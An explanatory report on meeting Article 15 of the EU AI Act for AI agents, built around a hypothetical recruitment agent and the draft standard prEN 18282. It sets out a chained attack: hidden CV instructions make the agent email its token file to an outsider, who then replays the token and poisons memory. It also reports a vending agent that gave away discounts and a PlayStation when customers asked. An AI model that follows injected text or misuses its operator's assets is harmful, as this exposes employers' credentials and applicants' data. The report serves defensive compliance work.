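# Securing AI agents under Article 15 of the EU AI Act: matching threats to mitigations

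## How an AI agent works and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or code, with little human approval between steps. Most agents today combine a large language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions. Traficom's *Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026), guidance from Finland's transport and communications agency, distinguishes agents from AI assistants by what prompts each step. An assistant needs a new prompt from its user at each turn, while an agent uses the output of its last action to start the next. This makes agents useful for long tasks, but it also means that text written by a stranger can cause an agent to send an email or change a database record before any employee has seen that text.

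A hypothetical recruitment agent, built by a software company and used by a mid-sized employer, reads 2,000 CVs a month, searches a store of 50,000 earlier applications, scores candidates, books interviews and sends email. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same actions for recruitment agents in general and classes such agents as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

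### The agent loop

Suppose a CV comes in for a job as a payroll accountant. The host program, meaning the ordinary software that runs the agent, works through a loop:

1. The host program assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the job requirements, a list of available tools and the text of the CV, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns a tool call. This is a short structured request with the name of a tool and the values to feed it, for instance a search of earlier applications for payroll experience.
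3. The host program runs the search.
4. The host program adds the results to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model.
5. The model returns another tool call, perhaps to record a score, and the cycle repeats until it returns a final answer instead.

In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the developer of the Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own". An attacker who steers the model's output therefore controls only requests. What those requests achieve depends on what the host program will execute, and with which rights. (For some tools, such as web search, the model's vendor runs the code on its own servers, and several searches may be over before the host program receives anything.)

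Because of the resending in step 4, a sentence that enters with the CV in the first round is still in the prompt in the eighth, when the model writes an email.

Nothing in that prompt firmly separates instructions from data. The developer's instructions and the applicant's CV reach the model as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and the model computes a likely continuation of the whole. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can ensure that a value never runs as a command, but a language model enforces no such boundary. The post describes a system for recruiters whose prompt asks for a score and then includes the candidate's CV. If the CV contains a hidden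 line telling the system to approve the candidate, the model receives that line in the same stream as the recruiter's request.

### What surrounds the model

A language model on its own exposes its prompt, its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its output to attack. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent adds tool interfaces, a memory, channels to other agents, credentials, a file system and a state that persists for minutes or hours.

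Some tools fetch data and others act on outside systems, for example by writing to a database. The risk often comes from combining tools. A file reader and an email sender are each harmless alone, but an agent with both can email a company's files to someone outside it.

A retrieval store is a collection of documents that the agent searches while it works. Software converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's vector. The host program then pastes those documents into the prompt. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets an agent use an organisation's records without retraining the model.

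Persistent memory works in a similar way, except that the agent writes some of it. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory store in which the host program saves entries at a user's request and the agent saves observations for later. Before a new task, a recall step selects a few entries and inserts them into the prompt, so a note the agent saved during one task can influence a decision months later.

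Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to access other services. According to *MalTool* (2026), developers commonly store them in a plain configuration file, in the same file system as the memory and the document collection, and a tool that the user installs inherits the agent's access to that file system.

Finally, an agent can call other agents much as it calls tools. Developers split work this way because an agent with a narrow task and few tools tends to call those tools more accurately. But this adds another channel through which text enters a model.

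*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the attack surface as growing with the product of these additions, not their sum. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it reflects how each new part can combine with every part already there, as with the file reader and the email sender.

### Delegated access: OAuth and MCP

Before the agent can send mail from a recruiter's mailbox, the mail service needs evidence that the recruiter agreed. The crude solution is to give the software the recruiter's password. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the software then has to store the password and can reach far more than it needs, and the recruiter can revoke its access only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it. OAuth, the standard defined in that document, replaces the password with an access token, a digital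 credential that lets software call a service within stated limits and for a stated time.

The recruiter signs in at an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and approves a specific request, such as sending email from one mailbox. The server gives the agent an access token, which the agent attaches to each request. The mail service checks the token and carries out the request. The agent never receives the password. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire. An agent can also hold a token in its own name, for resources that no single employee owns.

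Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that the holder need not prove possession of a cryptographic key.

An ordinary app acts more or less together with the person who clicks "approve", but an agent can act more independently. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the token as the owner's authority on loan and notes that OAuth records consent only once, at the start. The agent may then make hundreds of calls, including some the owner never imagined.

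The agent also needs a common way to connect to all these services. Developers used to write a custom connector for every new data source, a problem that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* addressed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, and its documentation compares it to a USB-C port. It has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with it.

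The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) has the host program create one client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server. A server offers one focused service, such as access to a mailbox. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification assigns OAuth roles to the MCP client, which obtains and presents the token, and the MCP server, which accepts it and releases the data. By design, servers should not read the whole conversation or look into one another. But the host program gathers results from all of them, so an email from a stranger and a record from an internal database can end up side by side in the model's input.

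### The recruitment agent in detail

The employer's agent reaches each service through an MCP server and holds three bearer tokens. The scheduling agent, a helper, holds two more. The table's last column matters most for security because it shows whose words can reach a model.

| Part | Use | Credential | Who supplies the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant tracking system | Delivers new CVs, records scores | Access token in the agent's own name | Any applicant |
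| Store of 50,000 applications | Supplies earlier candidates for comparison | Access token, read-only | Anyone who has ever applied |
| Recruitment mailbox | Sends and receives email | Access token delegated by a recruiter | Anyone who writes to the address |
| Memory | Keeps notes on recruiters' preferences and past decisions | None; files on the agent's server | Recruiters and the agent itself |
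| Scheduling agent | Takes over shortlisted candidates and books interviews | Its own access tokens for the calendar and the HR database | The recruitment agent, interviewers |

The agent also has a file reader, which opens CVs on the server where it runs. The configuration file with its three tokens is on the same server. At the end of each month, a job copies the new applications into the store.

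Applicants supply most of the text and have an interest in the result. Barach (2026) notes in *ResumeShield* that CV screening is an unusual kind of assessment because the person being assessed writes the document. Some applicants exploit this. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 196,682 real CVs and found text hidden from human readers in about 1% of them. At that rate, the agent receives around 20 such CVs a month and already has about 500 in its store.

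More than 90% of these cases consist of hidden keywords, such as skills the applicant may not have. The rest give the model instructions, and this employer would receive one or two such CVs a month. That estimate could be too high, because manual checks suggest that about one in seven of the detector's flags was false. It could also be too low, because the detector may have missed cases, which is why Zhang and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound.

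### Six threats to the agent

Prompt injection and data poisoning are AI-specific threats, which work through the model or its data. Token replay is a conventional threat that would work just as well against software with no model. The other three threats can work through the model or its data, or by conventional means.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to divert it from its task. It is indirect when the instructions are in a document, web page or tool result that the agent processes, so the attacker needs no access to the agent itself. Here the attacker would most obviously use a CV, but an email to the recruitment address would also work.

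Data poisoning is tampering with the data a system learns from or, in a wider sense, retrieves, to change its behaviour. Anyone can add to the store of 50,000 applications by applying for a job, and a batch of invented applications could shift the comparisons behind every later score. An attacker could also poison the memory with a false note about what recruiters prefer. The note would stay there until someone deleted it, whereas an injection into a system without memory affects only one session.

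In token replay, someone captures and reuses a token that the authorization server issued to another party. If the mailbox token turns up in a log file, whoever finds it can send mail as the recruiter from any computer. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that such requests look legitimate to the service that receives them.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into acting for them. The agent may read every applicant's file, but applicants may not read each other's. An applicant who gets the agent to quote a rival's file in an email is using the agent's access to see it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason. The problem also occurs without a model. An MCP server that passes requests on to another company's service can give an attacker access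 that the user never consented to.

Privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond those granted. Suppose the employer installs an add-on that converts CVs between file formats. It needs access to a single document, but it runs with the agent's access to the server, so it can take all three tokens from the configuration file. The add-on ends up with rights that nobody meant it to have, whereas a confused deputy misuses rights it already has.

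Lateral movement is the spread of an attack from one compromised component to others. The recruitment agent cannot open the HR database, but it sends work as text to the scheduling agent, which can. Traficom warns that a single agent affected by prompt injection can contaminate the operation of an entire multi-agent system.

### How one attack combines them

An outsider applies for the payroll job with a CV that contains hidden instructions. The prompt injection is complete when the file reader passes this text to the model. The model then uses the file reader to open the configuration file, which is unrelated to scoring, and emails the contents to an outside address. The agent is a confused deputy because it used its own permissions to do things the outsider had no right to do.

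The outsider now has the mailbox token and replays it from another computer. This is a privilege escalation, because someone who could at first only submit a CV can now read and send the recruiter's mail. Meanwhile, the agent passes the candidate to the scheduling agent with a summary that repeats the hidden text. If the scheduling agent's model also follows that text, the attack has moved laterally to a component with access to staff records. At the end of the month, the routine job copies the CV into the store, where later searches can retrieve it again.

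Any step in this chain may fail, and David C expects attackers to need several attempts before an injection works. The first steps are still realistic. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Traficom cites, allowed commands planted in emails to extract sensitive information. The later steps depend less and less on the model, and replaying the stolen token doesn't depend on it at all. If the employer switches the agent off at that point, the loop stops, but the token keeps working until it expires or the authorization server revokes it.

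## What Article 15 requires, of whom and from when

The software company that built the recruitment agent will have to show that the agent can withstand attacks like this one. This duty comes from Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 15 covers only high-risk AI systems. It names no particular controls, so a company has to work out what a few general phrases require of its product.

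### The five paragraphs

The adopted text of Article 15(1), reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act service desk, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggest that a metric with low variance over time could count as consistent, but how much variance is tolerable depends on the system.

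They also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most machine learning research tests models. They conclude that a provider has to assess each component separately and then use those assessments to judge the whole system. For the recruitment agent, the components include the retrieval store, the memory, the tool connections and the credentials as well as the language model. A report from the model's developer on how well the model resists attack would cover only the language model.

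Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, which the provider chooses. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that accuracy means much for many agent tasks, because people don't agree on a right answer. That problem arises when the recruitment agent scores candidates, but not when it books interviews, because a booking can be checked against the agreed time.

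Paragraph 4 deals with robustness. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, in particular those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, and may use backups or fail-safe plans.

The same paragraph requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Nolte and colleagues take "continue to learn" to mean that the model keeps updating its parameters. The recruitment agent's memory grows, but its model stays fixed. The agent might note that recruiters prefer candidates from large firms, score the next candidates accordingly, and then record the resulting shortlist as further evidence of the preference. On Nolte and colleagues'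 reading, the rule does not cover this loop, though the provider may still have to deal with it under paragraph 1 because it can reduce accuracy. Nannini and colleagues count memory accumulation as a form of the "adaptiveness" in the Act's definition of an AI system, which gives some support to a wider reading of "continue to learn".

Under the security duty in paragraph 5, a high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Its technical defences must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, address a list of AI-specific attacks. Some papers, including one by Nannini and colleagues, cite this duty as Article 15(4), but it is Article 15(5) in the adopted text.

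### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4), on robustness, as covering unintentional causes of failure, and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate ones. The same weakness can raise both issues. If an applicant pastes an entire job advertisement into a CV, including the line "email your documents to our HR department", and the agent obeys it, that is a robustness failure. It is a cybersecurity failure if the applicant plants a similar line on purpose.

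The split doesn't match the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidental causes, as Nolte and colleagues note. The AI Act nevertheless relies on certificates issued under that law. Machine-learning researchers use yet another division, with "adversarial robustness" meaning resistance to deliberate manipulation, which is mostly cybersecurity in the AI Act's terms.

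The two duties also differ in strength, since a system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues explain that a provider can do more about faults in its own product than about the behaviour of attackers. For agents, the difference may be small in practice, because many measures protect against both. A rule that stops the recruitment agent from opening its configuration file works whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instruction.

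Organisational measures, such as staff procedures, appear only in paragraph 4, while paragraph 5 refers to technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether providers must also take organisational measures for security, which other EU laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require explicitly. It would be unwise to read much into the omission, because a technical measure such as revoking a stolen token at night depends on somebody being on call.

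### What "appropriate" means

The Act does not quantify an appropriate level of security. Nolte and colleagues derive the test from other articles. Article 8(1) refers to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires a risk management system and allows some risk to remain after measures are in place, provided that this residual risk is acceptable. The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights.

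A provider therefore doesn't have to prove that no attack can succeed. Nolte and colleagues think that would be impossible, since nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. But the provider has to reassess regularly whether its level of protection is still appropriate, because a level that was appropriate at launch may stop being so if a better defence becomes generally accepted.

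The words "where appropriate" do a different job. They qualify the list at the end of paragraph 5, which names five things:

- **Data poisoning:** here only of the training data set.
- **Model poisoning:** manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion:** inputs designed to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** according to Nolte and colleagues, attempts to extract information about the model or its training data.
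- **Model flaws:** a term without an established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues propose to read it as flaws that let an attacker exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities.

A provider must consider every item but need not have a measure against each one. The recruitment agent's provider doesn't train the language model, so it may reasonably leave most defences against poisoned training data to the model's developer. It could hardly justify omitting defences against manipulated inputs, because strangers send the agent 2,000 CVs a month.

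The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. The Act doesn't define these verbs, and "control for" is odd wording. On a natural reading, the company prevents an attack by removing hidden text from CVs, and detects one by noticing that the agent has opened its configuration file. It responds by revoking the stolen token, and resolves the problem by deleting the malicious CV from the store and fixing the vulnerability. It controls for attacks by limiting the damage when one succeeds. A filter on incoming CVs, however good, covers only prevention.

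The list applies to "AI specific vulnerabilities". Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with fixed rules written by people. A program with fixed rules would not follow an instruction hidden in a CV, so prompt injection is AI-specific by this test. Access tokens in a plain configuration file would be just as exposed, so that vulnerability is not AI-specific, but it still falls under the general duty, which covers system vulnerabilities of any kind.

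### Which agents are high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, such as education or employment. Nannini and colleagues place recruitment agents under Annex III, point 4(a).

Some systems in these areas are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk of harm. A provider that relies on this exception must document its assessment before it markets the system, and authorities can ask to see it. An agent that only books interview rooms might qualify. The recruitment agent scores people and so influences who gets a job, which would make the exception very hard for its provider to justify.

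It is less clear whether general-purpose agents are high-risk, since a company can sell one as an office assistant and a customer can use it to rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. One disclaimer is not enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

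Article 15 does not apply to agents outside these categories. The classification depends on the field of use, not the agent's powers, so a coding agent that can deploy software to a company's servers may hold far more dangerous permissions than the recruitment agent and still fall outside the article. Nannini and colleagues list other rules that can apply to such agents, including the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act and, for a coding agent whose work goes into products with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of those products. An agent that handles personal data also comes under the GDPR, which requires technical and organisational security measures.

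### Who has to do what

The Act gives providers and deployers very different amounts of work. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting.

| Role | In the example | Duties that bear on security |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The software company | Ensure compliance with Article 15 (Article 16(a)); run a continuous risk management system (Article 9); tell deployers the expected level of cybersecurity and the known risks (Article 13) |
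| Deployer | The employer | Take technical and organisational measures to use the system as instructed (Article 26(1)); monitor it and keep logs (Article 26(5) and (6)) |
| Supplier of a model, tool or service | The model's developer, sellers of connectors | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs (Article 25(4)) |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | The language model's developer | Inform providers about the model's capabilities and limits (Article 53); for models with systemic risk, also carry out adversarial testing and protect the model itself (Article 55) |

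Gardhouse and colleagues criticise how little the Act requires of deployers. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which the deployer often decides. In the example, the employer installed the file converter that could read all three tokens. Whether this breached Article 26 depends on what the software company wrote in its instructions. If the instructions didn't cover add-ons, the employer followed them. A provider would do well to state in the instructions which tools and permissions it assumed in its security assessment.

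Model developers know more about the model than anyone else in the chain, but they can't foresee every agent people will build on it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that developers' duty to inform providers is underspecified. A developer could report strong performance and add only general caveats, and the provider would have few procedural means to demand more.

Written agreements under Article 25(4) can fill part of this gap, but the provision exempts anyone who releases a tool or component as free, open-source software, unless it is a general-purpose AI model. If the software company connects the agent to the calendar through an open-source MCP server, the server's developer has no obligation to the company under this provision. The company remains responsible for the whole system, so it has to examine the server itself.

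A customer that turns a general office agent into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in the table's first row. The original provider must then cooperate by supplying documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. A small employer could therefore take on Article 15 duties without noticing, and without help from the company that built the agent.

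### From when

Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this shortly before that date. High-risk systems under Annex III, including the recruitment agent, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May. That must be a mistake, because the regulation dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

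Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly bought itself time. For Article 15 this is close to the truth, since the amendments leave its wording alone. Some of them do affect how it works:

- A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 for AI in regulated products, where sector-specific law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Annex III systems such as the recruitment agent don't benefit.
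- A new Article 42(3) repeats in the AI Act a link to the Cyber Resilience Act.
- Breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25(2) and (4) can now lead to fines.

Systems already on the market get further relief. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system launched before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that one unit of the same type and model, lawfully on the market before the date, is enough to cover later units. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

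If the software company launches its product in early 2027 and never changes it, Article 15 may never apply to it. But this rule suits machines better than agents, because companies often replace an agent's underlying model, add tools and widen its permissions. The regulation doesn't specify which of these count as significant changes in design. Giving the agent access to the HR database could well count, because it adds a new kind of action and a new way to cause harm. A provider that plans to keep developing its agent should probably treat December 2027 as its deadline.

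### Routes to presumed compliance

A provider can argue directly from the text that its measures are appropriate. The Act also offers shortcuts that give the provider a presumption of compliance with the requirements they cover.

The main route is the harmonised standard, a European standard cited in the Official Journal. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, while the rest were still in development. Article 15 needs at least two of the unfinished standards, the drafts prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. Nannini and colleagues reported a target of late 2026 for completing the programme, but a finished standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is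 cited in the Official Journal. No provider can yet rely on this route for Article 15.

Article 42(2) offers a second shortcut, through the Cybersecurity Act. A system with a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under that Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate or statement covers them. If an agent were certified for sound encryption and access control but not tested against manipulated inputs, its provider would still have to deal with prompt injection separately.

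The third route is through the Cyber Resilience Act. As the European Parliament and Council describe it, Article 12 of that Act sets three conditions: the system must meet the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements, the manufacturer's processes must meet them too, and the EU declaration of conformity must cover the requirements of Article 15. The wording of the new Article 42(3) is blunter, that such systems "shall be deemed to comply", but it refers back to the same conditions, and according to the recital the relationship between the two laws should not change. This route does not cover accuracy and robustness, which need separate evidence.

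All this presupposes that the agent falls within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, and an agent sold purely as an online service may not. The Act regulates products with digital elements, which clearly include a program that the employer installs on its own server. An agent that runs on the software company's servers and that recruiters open in a browser looks more like a service. Mixed cases are harder to classify because the Act also covers remote data processing that a product needs in order to work, so an installed component, such as a desktop program, could bring the servers behind it into scope. Regulation 2026/1744 doesn't settle which agents are in scope, because Article 42(3) applies only where a system already is. A company that sells its agent only online shouldn't rely on this presumption unless it has established that the Act applies.

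### Does the article fit agents?

The EU adopted the AI Act before agents were widely used, and experts disagree about how well Article 15 suits agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find the article broad enough to address many kinds of manipulation, but consider its list of vulnerabilities ill-suited to agents. The listed attacks tamper with data, models or inputs at particular points. An attacker may instead use an agent to carry out a plan over a long period, or to combine actions that are harmless on their own.

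Nannini and colleagues argue from the general duty that any standard applying it to systems with tools must address privilege management, meaning control over what the agent may access and do. They want this control outside the generative model, so that a manipulated model can't override it.

The list's wording mostly supports Gardhouse and colleagues. A CV with hidden instructions fits "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" fairly easily, but nothing in the list resembles a stolen token, an excessive permission or a malicious message passed from one agent to another. Legally, the omission matters less than it seems to, because the measures "shall include" those on the list and may need to include others. The harm is more likely to be practical, since a team that uses the list as a checklist would examine the recruitment agent's model thoroughly but might never look at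 its configuration file.

The case for privilege controls rests on the words "resilient" and "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". If nobody can make a language model fully resistant to manipulation, a resilient system has to limit what a manipulated model can do. The argument is persuasive, but "must" goes a little further than the text. Article 15 prescribes a result, and a provider might reach it in another way, for example by having a recruiter approve every outgoing email. Nannini and colleagues present the point as an inference from the law, not as a description of what the draft standard contains. Even so, a provider that gives an agent broad permissions would have to explain why they are appropriate, which would be hard to do if an agent that reads CVs could also open a file of access tokens.

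The general duty also has a gap. In the earlier example, the theft of the mailbox token fits the wording because it made the agent send an email it should not have sent. But when the outsider replays the token from another computer, the target is the mail service, and the agent's "use, outputs or performance" may not change. The replay fits only if the agent's credentials count as part of the system, so that misusing them alters its use. Nolte and colleagues support a broad reading, describing the paragraph as protection against unauthorised access and the theft of sensitive information, among other things. The text permits this reading without requiring it.

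A job applicant who manipulates the agent's scoring is clearly an "unauthorised third party", because applicants belong to neither the provider nor the deployer, and permission to submit a CV doesn't include permission to change the scoring. It is harder to say whether the term covers a recruiter who persuades the agent to reveal a colleague's salary, because the recruiter is a legitimate user.

Such users can do real damage. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The people who exploited the agent were its customers, so they didn't need to break in.

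The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15(5) can be read by status, so that anyone with an account is authorised and falls outside the provision, or by act, so that users become unauthorised when they exceed the rights the deployer granted. The second reading makes more sense for security, where an insider who exceeds their rights is a standard threat. It also fits the literature better. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the duty as covering attempts by "users or third parties", and Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks, in which someone gets a model to ignore its safety rules, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. But the words "third parties" weigh against the second reading. A recruiter acting for the employer is not obviously a third party to the employer's own system, and Gardhouse and colleagues' phrase is wider than the law's.

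Even if a court held that Article 15(5) covers only outsiders, the software company would still have to consider manipulation by users in its risk management. Article 9 requires the provider to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. It is foreseeable that a curious recruiter might try to manipulate the agent.

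## Building the table of threats, duties and measures

A table with one row for each threat is a practical way to organise the work that Article 15 leaves to the provider. Each row links the threat to the words of the law, the measures against it and the evidence that those measures work. The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives a sequence for filling in the table. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that the Commission asked to write standards for the AI Act, drafted it to support Article 15(5).

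### What the draft is and where it stands

The draft is not yet a European standard, let alone a harmonised one, and its text may still change. CEN-CENELEC sent it out for enquiry, a consultation through the national standards bodies, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Comments on the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), closed on 15 July. CEN-CENELEC has scheduled publication for 12 January 2027. The request behind the work, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), expires on 28 February 2027, so a delay of seven weeks would push publication past that date.

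A formal vote normally comes between enquiry and publication, and CEN-CENELEC's project stages for prEN 18282 include one. But CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary exception that lets an AI standard skip the vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome. Comments are then left for the standard's next version. If prEN 18282 takes that route, the published text will probably stay close to the draft. Either way, a provider should cite the Act first in its table and the draft's clauses second, because clause numbers can change.

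Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has got further. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

The free sample of prEN 18282 contains the introduction, the scope, definitions and a full list of clause headings. The requirements themselves are in the paid text, which DIN sells from €149.80. A team can take its order of work from the headings, and Traficom's guidance on agents describes much of what the team can do at each step.

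### The steps in order

Clause 5 of the draft covers the overall framework and how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate. Clauses 6 to 10 cover circumstances and assets, vulnerabilities, threats, risks and measures, in that order.

The team starts with the circumstances (clause 6). The draft distinguishes an AI system's environment (long-term structural factors) from its circumstances (short-term conditions that shape a risk). The recruitment agent's environment includes the employer's server and mail service, while a graduate hiring campaign that triples the number of CVs is a circumstance. The campaign matters because recruiters will then check fewer scores by hand. Traficom recommends interviewing future users at this stage and asking whether they might want to use the agent for anything beyond its main purpose. If a recruiter says they would like it to look up salaries, that is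 a foreseeable misuse.

Clause 6 also covers assets, the things worth protecting. For Traficom, an agent's assets are the data it processes, its most important functions and the systems connected to it, and Traficom suggests ranking them by how much they would interest an attacker. The team then lists the users and their access rights, the outside services and libraries the agent depends on, and the data flows between all of these. A data flow diagram should mark the trust boundaries, the points where authentication must take place. In the example, it would also show a stranger's CV entering the model's prompt.

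Annex D of the draft has a binding list of AI-specific assets. Access tokens are ordinary credentials, so a team working only from such a list could easily overlook the configuration file.

Vulnerabilities come next (clause 7), followed by threats (clause 8). A vulnerability is a weakness, and a threat is something that could exploit it. The recruitment agent's model is vulnerable because it has no firm boundary between instructions and data, and an applicant who hides instructions in a CV is a threat. Traficom advises collecting as many threats as possible, however unlikely they seem, because the team judges likelihood later. It suggests workshops of two to three hours per stage, with the architect, the project manager and the people responsible for the business and its risks.

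In clause 9 the team assesses the risks that the threats pose, combining the probability of harm with its severity, and decides which risks it can accept. The results feed into the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act requires, rather than a separate one. A companion draft for that system, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went to enquiry in May.

Clause 10 groups measures by the five attack types in the Act's list, then by the Act's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The draft defines "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time, for instance by stopping it from spreading. Clauses 11 and 12 cover testing and documentation.

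Traficom wants the team to repeat the exercise after every major change in architecture or personnel. For the recruitment agent, a new language model or a new tool should count as a major change.

### Sorting AI-specific from conventional threats

CEN-CENELEC says the draft "focuses exclusively on AI-specific cybersecurity aspects" and that conventional requirements for the supporting infrastructure still apply but are outside its scope. The project abstract published by DIN also explicitly excludes "conventional cybersecurity".

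The team therefore has to sort every threat. Nolte and colleagues' test, whether a weakness would disappear if fixed rules replaced the model, gives this result for the recruitment agent:

| Threat | Under prEN 18282 | Under Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a CV | Inside, as indirect prompt injection | Manipulated inputs |
| Invented applications in the store, false notes in the memory | Inside, as data poisoning | General duty |
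| Replay of the stolen mailbox token | Outside | General duty, if the token counts as part of the system |
| An MCP server that gives an attacker access the user never consented to (confused deputy) | Outside | General duty |
| A file converter that reads all three tokens (privilege escalation) | Outside | General duty |
| Hidden instructions that reach the scheduling agent (lateral movement) | Inside, as indirect prompt injection | Manipulated inputs |
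| A stolen token that opens another system (lateral movement) | Outside | General duty, on the same condition as token replay |

Suppose the software company follows every clause of the draft and does nothing more. It strips hidden text from CVs, tests the model with planted instructions and screens the store for invented applications. These measures are sensible, but the company's table has no row for the agent's configuration file. Nobody has checked how long the mailbox token in that file stays valid, whether it works from another computer or who can revoke it at night. Then a CV arrives with its instructions in visible text. The filter lets it through, and the agent emails the file to an outsider, who can read the recruiter's mail until the token expires.

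The draft's division of labour has some justification, because standards for passwords, networks and access control already exist and a second set of rules could contradict them. But the draft has no normative references, which are documents that a user must also apply, so it doesn't direct providers to any particular standard for conventional security. Annex B recommends including AI in the company's information security management, and Annex C lists related standards, but both annexes are informative (not binding). None of the clause headings mentions credentials, permissions or access rights, although Nannini and colleagues argued that a standard for systems with tools must address them.

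The European Commission asked for more than this. It requested security specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(5), which include the general duty. The request allows for several standards, so another document could still fill the gap. A standard that covers a requirement only in part must list the missing parts in its Annex Z (Annex ZA in this draft). Providers should read that annex first when the final text appears, because the annex will show the limits of any presumption of compliance.

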